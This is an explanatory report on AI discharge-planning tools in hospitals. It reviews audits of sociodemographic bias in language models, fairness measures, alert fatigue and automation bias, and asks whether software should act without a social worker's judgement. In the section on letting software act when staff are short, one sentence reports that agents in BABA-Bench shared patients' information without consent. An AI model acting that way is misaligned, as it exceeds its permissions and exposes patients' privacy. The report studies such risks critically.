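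Wong's best point is that these symptoms were urgent for everybody. Gemini failed to send more than a third of the patients from richer areas to an emergency department, and a defence of its higher rate for poorer areas can't excuse that. The higher rate does have a reasonable defence, because a poor patient in the United States may wait months for a specialist, while an emergency department must treat anyone who turns up, so sending more poor patients there could be good practical advice. Wong takes this defence seriously but replies that a ZIP code describes an area and not a person, and that patients cannot correct an assumption they never see.

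### Choosing between two patients

Hospitals also have to ration resources such as a social worker's time, and they could use software to decide which patient comes first. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested how OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest made such choices in October 2025. The seven scenarios covered resources including a place on a social worker's intensive caseload, home monitoring, and a grant for rehabilitation technology. In each of 30,618 comparisons, the model had to give the resource to one of two patients. The instructions stated that both had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

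If social details made no difference, each patient would have an even chance after allowing for the order in which they appeared. The details moved that chance a long way:

| Detail | Compared with | Change in the chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| High-status job | Hourly or service work | −19.5 points |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service work | −2.6 points |
| Friend of the institution's leadership | No connection | −19.4 points |
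| Major donor | No donations | −18.0 points |
| Black | White | +16.3 points |
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 points |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 points |

The model reversed the unfair preference that human institutions have often shown for donors and friends of the director. It did not consistently follow the principle that scarce help should go to those who have had least, which some people would use to defend this reversal. It favoured people with hourly jobs over unemployed patients, and 60-year-olds over 90-year-olds. Gandhi and Balas object mainly that the model applied preferences nobody had stated or approved.

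The design probably exaggerates the effects. The model could not declare a tie, toss a coin or ask a person, so a slight preference could decide its choice. It also picked the patient presented first in 76.6% of comparisons, and most of the social details shifted its choices less than this order effect did. Still, the model scored each patient's priority from 0 to 100 as well, and a high-status job lowered that score by 16.7 points. A social worker who saw only the score might well take it for a measure of need.

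### Nursing plans that assume a family

A tool that drafts care plans can also treat patients differently through what it includes in each plan. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 plans for a heart patient who became upset after a nurse failed to insert a drip. It wrote 100 plans for each of 96 versions of the patient, which varied by sex, age, income, education and urban or rural home. Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

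Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than plans for high-income patients to include changes to the patient's surroundings. For example, if 70% of high-income plans had included such changes, 63% of low-income plans would have. But when experienced cardiac nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5, they scored those for low-income patients 0.33 points higher for completeness and 0.18 points higher for being usable in practice than those for middle-income patients, so it's hard to say that poorer patients got worse plans.

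The results on family support matter more for discharge. GPT-4 was 62% more likely to include family support for elderly patients than for younger ones, 23% more likely for rural patients than for urban ones, and 10% more likely for those with less education. Bai and colleagues say in their discussion that GPT-4 included it less for low-income patients, but the adjusted results they report link it to age, home area and education, not to income.

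More family support for a patient may mean more work for a daughter. If software adds "involve the family in daily care" to Ruth's discharge plan because she is 79, the plan depends on her daughter Anna being available, which Ruth's age cannot show. A human planner would at least have a chance to hear from Anna that she isn't.

### How far the findings apply to discharge

Most of these audits tested triage, diagnostic tests or bedside care, and none tested a working discharge tool. The scenarios that Gandhi and Balas used come closest, since getting a social worker or home monitoring is often part of leaving hospital. Most of the patient descriptions were also short and invented, and a line about income stands out more in a paragraph than among the hundreds of pages in a real chart.

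The size and direction of these effects therefore can't be applied to discharge tools. Being poor led to fewer scans in one audit and more emergency referrals in another, so there is no good basis for predicting whether a discharge tool would offer Ruth more or less. But social details can still change a discharge tool's advice when the medical facts stay the same, and the explanation may not mention their influence.

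A hospital also can't assume that a newer model will fix the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated their test with GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. Each hospital would have to test its own model on the decisions that model supports. This wouldn't be hard with NYU Langone's tool, for instance, because a tester could change one line of the short risk summary and rerun the prediction.

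### Leaving social data out

Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on the obvious remedy of deleting income, housing and address from the tool's inputs. Deleting an input can make predictions worse for everyone, and a complex model can often infer the missing information from other data. They cite a model that identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do. In discharge planning, the type of insurance or a string of emergency visits could reveal much of the information in a deleted income field.

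Removing a social factor from a model can also hide patients' needs. SURGE-Ahead's model doesn't use living alone as an input, so its advice wouldn't change in a paired-patient test on that detail. The model would pass the test because it gives the same advice whether a patient has a husband to help at home or no one.

Keeping the data has the opposite risk, since a model with a record of Ruth's unpaid rent can be used to find her a grant or to lower her priority for rehabilitation. It seems best to decide whether to keep each detail separately for each decision. Gandhi and Balas suggest removing donor status, fame and connections to the hospital, which have no legitimate use. Whether a patient lives alone should stay. Income could be left out when judging how much rehabilitation a patient needs, then used to find out what might prevent the patient from getting it. The experts behind DIRECT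 did roughly the first part of this when they ignored insurance, but nobody added the second.

Telling a language model to ignore social details helps, but not reliably. Wong added one sentence telling the models to judge urgency without regard to job, insurance or address. Gemini's gap between ZIP codes fell from 11.4 points to 5.8, but it widened in one of the six pairs. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave ten freely available models a list of details to ignore when rating the urgency of children's emergency visits. One of the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, still changed its rating in 57% of tests that added a detail about insurance, income or housing.

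Further training worked better. Aljohani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on triage cases, and the share of its ratings that changed with such details fell from 17% to 5%. To check that the model hadn't just learned to ignore additions, they added that the child was having a seizure. The model raised the urgency every time, up from 86% before the training. Any paired-patient test needs a check like this, because a tool that always gives the same answer would otherwise get a perfect result.

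### Does the detail add help or take it away?

Counting changes is not enough, as the untrained version of Qwen2.5-7B shows. Adding "stable housing" to a case changed the model's rating 18.8% of the time, and adding "homelessness" changed it 18.2% of the time. Those figures look alike, but the changes went in opposite directions:

| Detail added | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
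| Homelessness or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% |

For discharge, a tester should make this comparison service by service. If adding "lives alone" to Ruth's case brings more hours of home help and leaves her therapy unchanged, the tool is working as it should. If adding "behind on her rent" brings a referral for financial help but removes inpatient rehabilitation, she has lost the service she most needs, even though a count of services would show no net change.

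Someone also has to decide what counts as help. Some patients may welcome a mental-health referral, while others may find it insulting, and an emergency visit can leave a poor patient with a large bill. A nursing home provides far more care than a weekly visit from an aide, but that extra care should not count as help if the tool suggests it because Ruth is poor and she wants to go home. Social workers and patients can judge this better than developers, and should help to write the list before the test begins.

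### Comparing missed needs

Testing a tool on paired patients shows how it responds to a detail, but not whether it serves real groups of patients equally well. To check that, a hospital can compare the share of needs the tool misses in each group. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend equal sensitivity across groups when a missed patient loses a chance of help, and this recommendation suits discharge planning.

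Suppose a tool flags patients as needing rehabilitation, and lower-income patients need it more often than higher-income patients. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the patients who need rehabilitation and 10% of those who don't.

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Need rehabilitation | 100 | 50 |
| Needs missed | 20 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 40 | 45 |
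| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 24% | 17% |

The tool misses a fifth of the needs in each group, so by that measure it is fair. But a flag is much less reliable for a higher-income patient, and the tool flags a larger share of the lower-income group. As long as need differs between the groups, no adjustment can make all three measures equal at once. Even a tool that made no mistakes would flag 20% of the lower-income group and 10% of the other. A hospital has to choose which measure to prioritize, and in this example missed needs seem the most important, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary conversation, while a missed patient may go home too weak to manage.

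If the tool missed lower-income patients more often than others, the hospital could lower the cut-off for flagging them, though anti-discrimination law may restrict separate cut-offs for some groups. A lower cut-off would also produce more false alarms, and Rajkomar and colleagues warn that staff may then learn to dismiss the flags for those patients.

They also describe equal allocation, which gives each group its proportionate share of a resource regardless of how accurate the predictions are. Chin suggests this for the Chicago case managers. It makes sense when the records understate one group's needs, because predictions that match those records then count as accurate even though they repeat past neglect. In the table above, where the needs are known, equal allocation would take flags away from the group that needs more.

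In practice, hospitals don't know every patient's needs, and past discharge destinations are a poor substitute because they don't show who went home only because no place was available. To count missed needs properly, therapists and social workers would have to assess some of the patients the tool did not flag. In the example, a random check of 100 unflagged patients from each group would find about five missed needs among the lower-income patients and two among the others, far too few to establish that the tool misses the same share of needs in both groups.

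## How discharge teams use prompts on the ward

Even an accurate and fair tool may change nothing if nobody sees its prompts in time to act on them. In *Optimizing Hospital Discharge Planning*, Sadel, Grant and colleagues (2026) studied the working conditions that prompts would have to fit into at two German university hospitals, but did not test a tool. Thirty-three discharge planning staff took part in workshops in 2023 and 2024, and 23 of them filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed two physicians and three nurses.

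### Late referrals and the number 1234

Staff said they often hear about a patient only the day before discharge. A plan takes six hours on average to prepare, and the patient has to consent in writing before most of the work can start. If a referral arrives at three in the afternoon for a patient who leaves the next morning, even a planner with no other patients doesn't have time to prepare an ordinary plan.

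Inaccurate records cause further delay. One planner described ringing a listed relative and reaching an ex-partner. When wards are short-staffed, people sometimes type a placeholder such as "1234" into a field, and a colleague has to find the real information later. Software that checks only whether a field has been filled in would accept the placeholder.

Workshop participants wanted software to check that information is complete before planning starts. One idea was to restrict access to the patient's record until someone has entered the Barthel Index, the score for everyday activities that SURGE-Ahead also uses. This could easily backfire, because a nurse who needs the record will enter any score to open it. Accepting "not yet assessed" would let the nurse continue without inventing a score.

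Most of the other requests were for help with coordination rather than predictions. Staff wanted alerts when a patient moves wards, dies, has an unplanned operation or has a new Barthel score. They also wanted an up-to-date list of care providers with free places, automatic form filling, and warnings about contradictory entries. Sadel and colleagues point out that simple rules in existing software could do much of this without AI, but hospital systems often don't exchange the data the rules would need.

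The questionnaire results are consistent with the complaints. Eight of 22 respondents spent more than half their working time documenting information to establish what care patients would need. Only eight people, all at one hospital, answered the questions about how well planning works. All eight said they often have too little time, and none thought planning usually runs smoothly.

Staff also asked for a flag that shows homelessness or addiction during rehabilitation planning, because either can complicate discharge or exclude a patient from some programmes. If a man with a broken leg has no address, a flag on his first day could give a social worker a week to find him a ground-floor room. But a physician who sees the flag may assume that no rehabilitation clinic will take him and never apply. It seems safest to send the flag to a social worker, who can ask the clinic about its admission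 rules, and to record the patient's need for rehabilitation whatever the clinic answers.

### Three predictions that staff could see

Reports from three US hospital systems describe what happened when staff could see a prediction. Dunn, Schmer and Truong, in *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool*, observed team meetings on two medical units at a large academic hospital and followed 170 patients who the 48-Hr Discharge Prediction Tool predicted would leave within two days. Heubeck, Engels and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning Algorithm Predicts Post Acute Care Needs*, studied 162 patients at Johns Hopkins, some of whose physicians could see a prediction of discharge destination. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, describe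 two years of using a readmission score at Duke's three hospitals.

| | 48-Hr tool | Johns Hopkins | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the prompt | Ward teams, mainly case managers | Physicians in one of two groups | Physicians and case managers in general medicine |
| What they did | Case managers used it for 95.9% of flagged patients | Asked for more early physiotherapy assessments | Were expected to discuss each high-risk patient and arrange help |
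| What changed | No patient outcomes reported | 35% of patients had an assessment within five days, against 25% when physicians could not see the prediction | Readmissions stayed at 10–12% |

Mount Sinai, where the 48-Hr tool's evaluators work, introduced a discharge-planning model in July 2019 to help staff decide which tasks to finish first. Teams discussed discharge planning for 97.3% of the flagged patients, but they may have discussed it for nearly all patients. Clinicians agreed with 53% of the positive predictions they commented on. This figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy, and it may understate overall agreement if clinicians were more likely to comment when they disagreed.

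Dunn and colleagues also interviewed 14 staff members. Some, especially hospital physicians and less experienced clinicians, barely used the tool. They hadn't heard of it, doubted its accuracy or didn't know how it worked. Many users had not helped develop or introduce it. The physician who orders a discharge can therefore be barely aware of a prompt that another member of the team uses every day.

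Of the three studies, the one at Johns Hopkins gives the best evidence that seeing a prediction changes what staff do. The prediction tool's inputs included the patient's living situation, age and mobility. Among patients predicted to need post-acute care, about 80% had an early therapy assessment when the physician could see the prediction, and about 50% when the physician could not. An assessment is a good response to an uncertain forecast because it produces new information. However, the study was small, and Heubeck and colleagues do not report whether patients left sooner or did better.

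### Duke's red scores

Duke introduced its readmission risk score in November 2017. The software, which came with the hospitals' Epic record system, recalculates each patient's score every four hours and shows it in red, yellow or green on staff patient lists. Physicians and case managers thought they could arrange extra help for about a quarter of discharges, so Duke set the red threshold to flag the top quarter of scores. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, because a flag helps only if staff have time to act on it.

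But the same threshold applied to every department, and general medicine patients are sicker than average. At Duke's main hospital, 17% of them returned within 30 days. According to the published rates, the score flagged 63.1% of those who returned and 34.5% of those who did not, or about 39% of all general medicine patients (0.17 × 63.1% plus 0.83 × 34.5%). A team with 20 such patients would see about eight turn red at some point in their stay, rather than the planned five, and about two of the eight would return within 30 days.

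It's hard to tell what the score changed. Two thirds of the main hospital's general medicine patients received some help that Duke tracked, such as transport, home health visits or a referral to a skilled nursing facility. Those who received help had higher scores on average, but sicker patients would have needed more help even without a score. The flat readmission rate doesn't show that the score failed. The data begin in January 2018, after the launch, so they would not show any fall in readmissions at launch. They also leave out patients who returned to a hospital outside the Duke system.

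Duke's monitoring is worth copying. Every quarter, physicians, case managers, statisticians and others reviewed the thresholds, the score's accuracy and the help patients received. They broke the results down by hospital and department, which revealed weaknesses that were not visible in the overall figures. At the Raleigh hospital, the overall AUC was 0.72, but for cancer patients it was 0.51, which is close to chance, though that figure was probably based on few patients. This kind of review can show that a score has stopped working, but finding out whether patients had the help they needed at home would require asking them.

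### How much time could an earlier meeting save?

Many hospitals hope that a prompt on the first day will shorten stays by bringing in a social worker sooner. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much stays might be shortened at a public hospital in San Francisco. Under the proposed rule, patients with complex discharge needs would meet a social worker or case manager 24 to 48 hours after admission. Within another day, staff would contact the services those patients need.

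Nobody had tried the rule, so the researchers simulated it. For each past stay, a language model read the notes and orders and worked out which events had to wait for which others. The researchers then moved the social-work meeting earlier and recalculated the rest. An event can happen only when everything it depends on has finished, so its time is the latest of those finishing times plus any further wait. An invented version of Ruth's stay shows why this matters:

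| Hours after admission | Actual | Earlier meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker meets Ruth and rings Anna | 80 | 36 |
| Home help is ready, 24 hours later | 104 | 60 |
| Physiotherapist confirms that Ruth can manage the stairs | 96 | 96 |
| Ruth leaves, 4 hours after both are done | 108 | 100 |

The meeting takes place 44 hours earlier, but Ruth leaves only 8 hours earlier because she still has to wait for the physiotherapist. If the physiotherapist had come at hour 104, Ruth would not have left any sooner with the earlier meeting.

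In the study, 69% of 2,193 stays qualified for earlier planning. In a sample of 150 of these, earlier planning would have shortened stays by an average of 15.7 hours, but the median was zero, so at least half the patients would have left no sooner. The average ranged from 3 hours for head injuries to almost 38 for strokes, with only 30 stays in each diagnosis group.

These estimates assume that the language model identified the right dependencies and that a social worker is always free. Vossler and colleagues therefore say their result can be read as an upper bound. Clinicians who reviewed it thought the model was still too optimistic about how early a social worker could resolve a patient's needs. The predictions of later waiting times were also weak. For this rule, they were off by about 24 hours on average, no better than using the typical delay between similar events.

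Another proposal, which looked more promising, would escalate any social work or therapy referral that was holding up discharge if nobody had seen the patient within 12 hours. It would save an estimated 26.6 hours per eligible stay, although the plausible ranges for the two proposals overlap. Responding quickly to referrals may matter at least as much as making them early.

### Following a wrong prompt

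Over-reliance, or automation bias, means trusting a tool's output too much and discounting evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the tool did not prompt them. A case manager who follows the tool's advice and books a nursing facility for Ruth after Anna has agreed to stay makes an error of commission. If nobody calls Anna because Ruth's risk score is low, that is an error of omission, which is much harder to notice.

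The clearest measurements of how wrong suggestions affect clinicians come from diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures don't show how often a working tool misleads people.

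The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice, changing a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 (7%) and a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

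None of these experiments involved discharge planning, where errors may be harder to spot. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but if nobody has asked Anna, a case manager cannot find her answer in the record.

Explaining a tool's advice does not reliably protect clinicians from bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* makes another common proposal, that clinicians form their own view before seeing the tool's. The evidence for this is mixed, since a trial that *AI Consilium* also cites found that AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the clinician's own opinion. In discharge planning, a better reason to talk to the family first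 is that the conversation supplies facts the tool doesn't have.

### Clicking past a right one

Staff can also ignore good advice. Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many alerts that they stop noticing them or dismiss them without thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, one of whom compared clearing alerts to a game of whack-a-mole. The doctors quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart to do something else. Some alerts were still useful when dismissed quickly, because a glance was enough to remind the doctors of something.

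At Mayo Clinic, two alerts prompt nurses to request a care management consultation for patients who may need discharge planning. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that these alerts appeared 174,916 times in the first half of 2023 and that staff overrode 86% of them. An expert panel explained that the hospital needs the alerts to meet regulatory requirements. Such requirements can keep an alert in place for years without evidence that it helps patients.

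Clinicians may override an alert because they want to check something first, so a high override rate does not prove that they are careless or disagree with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood-pressure alert for kidney patients that asked clinicians to give a reason for each override. In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), they said they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In discharge planning, needing to speak to a patient's daughter that evening is a good reason to put off a decision, provided that something reminds the nurse to do it.

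The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to track the override rate along with the reasons for overrides, response times and patient safety. A ward could also show routine information on the patient list and interrupt staff only when someone has to act that day.

### A procedure for Ruth's stay

The procedure below combines the more useful parts of this evidence. No hospital appears to have tested the whole procedure, but a few use or have studied similar individual steps.

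Case managers at Sentara Health, a US hospital system, use software that summarizes the chart and links each detail to its source. According to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* (November 2026), they asked for a summary of the last 24 hours, which is now the feature they use most. At Mayo Clinic, a member of the palliative care team checks a model's flags as they come in. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion* reports that timely referrals rose 44% in a randomized trial of the tool. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the human check contributed.

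| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show a prediction early in the stay | Compared at Johns Hopkins: more early therapy assessments |
| Show each fact with its source and date | In use at Sentara, effect on discharge untested |
| Mark what nobody knows yet | Reasoned proposal |
| Name the person who must ask | Reasoned proposal, with indirect support from Mayo's palliative care trial |
| Record agreement or override with a reason | In use for other alerts, a proposal for discharge |
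| Recheck when function or family circumstances change | German staff asked for alerts about function, effect untested |
| Look for missed needs afterwards | Duke monitored its score, but reviewing missed needs is a proposal |

**Tuesday: what is known.** Ruth came in on Monday night. The next morning, the case manager sees a short list beside the tool's prediction:

| Question | Answer so far | Source and date | Who must find out more |
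|---|---|---|---|
| Does she live alone? | Yes, up one flight of stairs | Admission note, Monday | Physiotherapist, who will test her on stairs |
| Who is her contact? | Anna, her daughter | Contact field, two years old | Social worker, who will check the number |
| Who can help at night? | Not yet asked | None | Social worker |
| Can she pay for an aide? | Not known, but her rent is overdue | Nurse's note, Tuesday | Social worker |
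| Where does she want to go? | Not yet asked | None | Social worker |

Teams should record "not yet asked" separately from "asked, but undecided" and "refused". They should also record the date, since a two-year-old phone number may now belong to someone else. Some facts should not appear on a screen that the whole team can open. UCSF's *The Whole Person Care Navigator* (2025) proposes software that would summarize social needs with quotations from the notes. In the comments on the proposal, one reader warned that information on violence or abuse could reach the wrong people.

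On Wednesday, the social worker talks to Ruth alone. Ruth wants to go home and agrees that the social worker can call Anna. Anna works nights, so the social worker rings in the late afternoon and asks what she could do on Friday night and the nights after. Anna can take two weeks' leave from Friday, but she has a bad back and can't lift her mother. The social worker records this as Anna's own answer, with the date.

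On Thursday, the tool, which has no information about Anna's leave, still suggests a skilled nursing facility. The team decides to send the patient home with an aide for bathing and visits from a therapist, and records "family help confirmed" as the reason for the override. A short menu could offer other reasons, such as a wrong or outdated fact, the patient's choice, no available place, the insurer's refusal, or a decision postponed until a named person has asked a question.

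If the obstacle is the lack of a place or a refusal to pay, the team should also record the care that Ruth needs. A team that agrees with the tool should note which fact it checked, because a click on "agree" doesn't show that anyone checked anything. Managers should not set targets for agreement, because a target like the one alleged at naviHealth could weaken independent review.

The physician also records when Ruth is medically ready to leave, separately from her expected discharge date. Pulluru and Birge, in *Effect of Documented 'Medical Readiness' on Accuracy and Timeliness*, studied 28,251 discharges in Nebraska. The expected date was accurate and entered at least a day ahead in 49.2% of cases when the team had recorded readiness, and in 27.2% when it had not. Teams that record readiness may simply be more careful, which could explain the difference. Having both dates would still show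 how long Ruth waited for help at home after she had recovered.

On Friday morning, Anna rings to say that her employer has refused the leave. The team should recheck the plan at once, as it should after a fall, a worse Barthel score or an unplanned operation. NYU Langone's prediction expires after five days and SURGE-Ahead plans to refer uncertain predictions to a geriatrician, but her call would trigger neither safeguard. The software can alert the team only once somebody has entered the news, so Anna needs a direct number for the social worker. If Ruth's sister offers to stay instead, the social worker has to ask her the same questions about nights and lifting, and someone has to book care from the third week, when the sister goes home.

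Duke's call centre rings high-risk patients within 48 hours of discharge. On that call, the caller could ask Ruth whether the aide came, whether she has her medicines and who is with her at night. The hospital should also ring some patients the tool did not flag, to find needs the tool missed.

For each missed need, the review should record whether nobody asked, somebody asked but found no service, or circumstances changed later, because the remedies differ. If nobody asked about Ruth's nights, the ward needs to change its routine or find more time for social workers. If the aide was booked but never came, a better prediction would not have helped, and the hospital needs to call the agency.

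## Whether a tool may act without a social worker's judgement

In the procedure for Ruth's stay, people made all the calls, decisions and bookings. Software could take over some of these steps. The German discharge planners in the study by Sadel and colleagues wanted software to contact insurers and even generate clinical orders when a patient meets set criteria.

The four actions that matter most are notifying a social worker, sending a referral to a service, setting a discharge date and choosing a discharge destination. They differ in how much a mistake harms the patient and how easily staff can undo it.

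| Act | What it takes to undo a mistake | What Ruth could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying a social worker | Closing the alert | Nothing, though another patient may wait longer |
| Sending a service referral | A cancellation, but the service has already read her details | Privacy |
| Setting a discharge date | A phone call before she leaves, perhaps a readmission afterwards | A safe first night at home |
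| Choosing a destination | A new plan before she leaves, a second move afterwards | Weeks of therapy, or her home |

The order of the last two is debatable. A wrong date can do harm within hours, if Ruth goes home on Friday and the aide doesn't start until Monday. A wrong destination may do more lasting harm, because she could lose her flat while she is in a nursing home.

A missing notification can also do harm. If social workers visit only the patients the software flags, anyone it misses gets no visit, so patients need another way to reach a social worker. US hospitals must offer something close to this. Under CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), the Medicare agency's guidance for hospital inspectors, a patient, a representative or a physician can request a discharge planning evaluation even if the hospital's screening did not select the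 patient.

### A caregiver who can't cope

Suppose Ruth goes home and is readmitted three months later with another chest infection. Anna moved in with her after the first stay, so the record now lists Anna as her caregiver. Anna still works nights and sleeps four hours a day. She has hurt her back lifting Ruth out of the bath and can't keep caring for her like this, but she hasn't told anyone at the hospital.

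Here the caregiver field is filled in correctly, whereas in earlier examples the record lacked a fact. Neither extracting more from the notes nor marking blank fields as unknown would reveal the problem. A tool that counts having a caregiver as a reason to go home will recommend discharge home, probably with more confidence than during the first stay.

### What a social-work assessment adds

A social worker who talks to Anna in private may learn within ten minutes that she is exhausted. If someone entered that in the record, a tool could use it. But besides filling gaps in the data, the assessment can change the patient's circumstances.

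Money is the clearest example. A tool treats Ruth's inability to pay for an aide as a fixed input, while a social worker can look for a benefit that would cover one. At both hospitals in the German study, social services advise patients on social law and financial aid. Case managers at one also help patients apply for a care level, the official rating that determines what someone receives from long-term care insurance. If Ruth gets a benefit that covers the aide, the best destination for her may change even if her health stays the same.

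Family help is negotiable too. Anna might keep caring for Ruth if somebody else did the bathing and she could sleep through three nights a week. No record could contain that offer before the social worker talks to Anna, because she may not have thought of it. The social worker would then have to ask Ruth, who may not want a stranger in her bathroom, and take the answer back to Anna.

The patient also has to agree. German hospitals have a legal duty under section 39(1a) of Book V of the Social Code to arrange the move to follow-up care, but they need written consent from the patient or a legal representative. Sadel and colleagues report that some patients decline despite a clear need, and that hospitals don't always document consent consistently.

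Software can check whether a signed form exists, but checking whether Ruth understood it, or whether Anna had any authority to sign it for her, is much harder. If Ruth understands the risks and still wants to go home, her social worker has a professional duty to respect that. The code of ethics of the US National Association of Social Workers lets social workers limit a client's choices only when the client or others face a serious, foreseeable and imminent risk.

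Some patients are under pressure. Ruth might say she wants to go home when Anna is in the room, but ask about nursing homes once Anna has left. Ruth may be afraid of disappointing her daughter, or Anna may be pushing her to go home because Anna has given up her own flat and has nowhere else to live. Seeing them separately is the obvious way to find out.

Neglect is also hard to recognize from a record. If Ruth arrives dehydrated, with a week of medicines untouched, someone may have neglected her and she may need protection. Or Anna may have slept through the day after a night shift, in which case Anna needs relief. A wrong accusation could take away the only help Ruth has. A language model could usefully flag the untouched medicines as a reason for a visit, but it can't determine from the notes which explanation is right. Social workers will sometimes get this wrong too, but they can ask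 more questions.

It is less clear how much social workers improve patients' outcomes. Sadel and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which structured communication at discharge reduced readmissions, and systematic discharge planning was associated with shorter stays and fewer readmissions for some groups. These results cover discharge planning as a whole, so they can't separate the social worker's contribution from the nurse's. The better argument for the assessment is that some plans will fail unless somebody has settled who will help the patient and who will pay for the care.

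### How many patients could have one

Figures from the German study give a rough idea of how scarce this time is. One of the two hospitals had 44,176 inpatient cases in 2023. Each hospital had about 15 to 20 discharge planning staff, and a plan took six hours on average. If each person spent 1,600 hours a year on plans and nothing else, the team could prepare this many:

| | 15 staff | 20 staff |
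|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 24,000 | 32,000 |
| Plans at six hours each | 4,000 | 5,333 |
| Share of inpatient cases | 9% | 12% |

The real share is probably lower, since nobody spends the whole year on plans. Most patients go home without needing a plan, but demand can be far higher than 12%. More than two thirds of stays in the San Francisco study qualified for earlier planning, although a public hospital in a large American city will have more of these patients than most hospitals.

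### Letting software act when staff are short

The case for automatic action starts from this shortage. If no social worker is free, a patient may otherwise be assessed late or not at all, and the delay itself does harm. CMS gives the example of a patient who prefers to go home and could manage there with community services. The hospital identifies the need too late, so the patient goes to a nursing facility, which staff can arrange faster. Software that started the process on the first day might have got this patient home.

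This is a strong argument for starting early, but most of the early work doesn't require the software to decide anything. It can notify a social worker at two in the morning and fill in forms for a person to send. It can also message ten agencies to check for a place for a woman who needs help with bathing, without naming her. Ruth could also agree on her first day that it may order a walking frame or contact a meal service. An automatic referral seems fine when the permission is that specific.

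Without such permission, the software could overstep as the agents in BABA-Bench did, some of which shared patients' information without consent.

On Ruth's second stay, a tool that could act alone would choose to send her home because she has a caregiver, and would set the date for Friday. Anna would learn of the plan when the hospital rang to say that her mother was ready. A staff shortage makes automatic decisions more tempting but also more dangerous, because a ward with too few staff to assess Ruth would also have too few to catch the mistake.

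### An assessment before any plan that depends on family or money

A hospital could instead forbid any such plan until a social worker has made an assessment. Records are weakest on these facts, and mistakes fall on people who can't easily fix them. Ruth can't climb the stairs to fetch help, and Anna can't take a second week off work. The rule would also protect Anna, who isn't a patient and has no chart. It would work on the second stay if the social worker saw her alone and asked about the nights.

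The number of staff needed depends heavily on how long each assessment takes. Suppose the discharge plan depends on family or money in 30% of the German hospital's inpatient cases, about 13,250 a year. At one hour each, the assessments would occupy about eight full-time staff, roughly half the team. At three hours each, they would occupy 25, more than the hospital has. Patients would have to wait, and some would end up in a nursing facility, as in CMS's example.

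The rule is also too broad. Almost every frail patient depends on family for something, and a man whose wife will drive him home and collect his tablets doesn't need an hour with a social worker. A narrower test would be whether the patient would still be safe if a particular relative did not come or a particular payment did not arrive. The man can take a taxi if his wife's car breaks down, but Ruth has no way to get out of the bath if Anna stops helping. A nurse could ask about this in a minute or two, which would leave the social workers more time for patients whose plans would fail without one person.

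### Review by any qualified clinician

US federal law doesn't require that a social worker develop or supervise a hospital discharge plan. A registered nurse or another qualified person may do so instead (42 CFR 482.43). According to CMS, everyone who does this work should know about the clinical, social, financial and physical factors that affect whether a patient's needs can be met.

There is a good case for this flexibility. A ward nurse who has watched Anna fall asleep in the visitor's chair three days running may know more about her than a social worker who meets her once. Hospitals also have many more nurses than social workers. In RACmonitor's *Updates to CMS CoP Interpretive Guidelines*, Tiffany Ferguson, a licensed social worker who runs a care management company, describes discharge planning by nurses and social workers as a specialized clinical function, not a clerical task.

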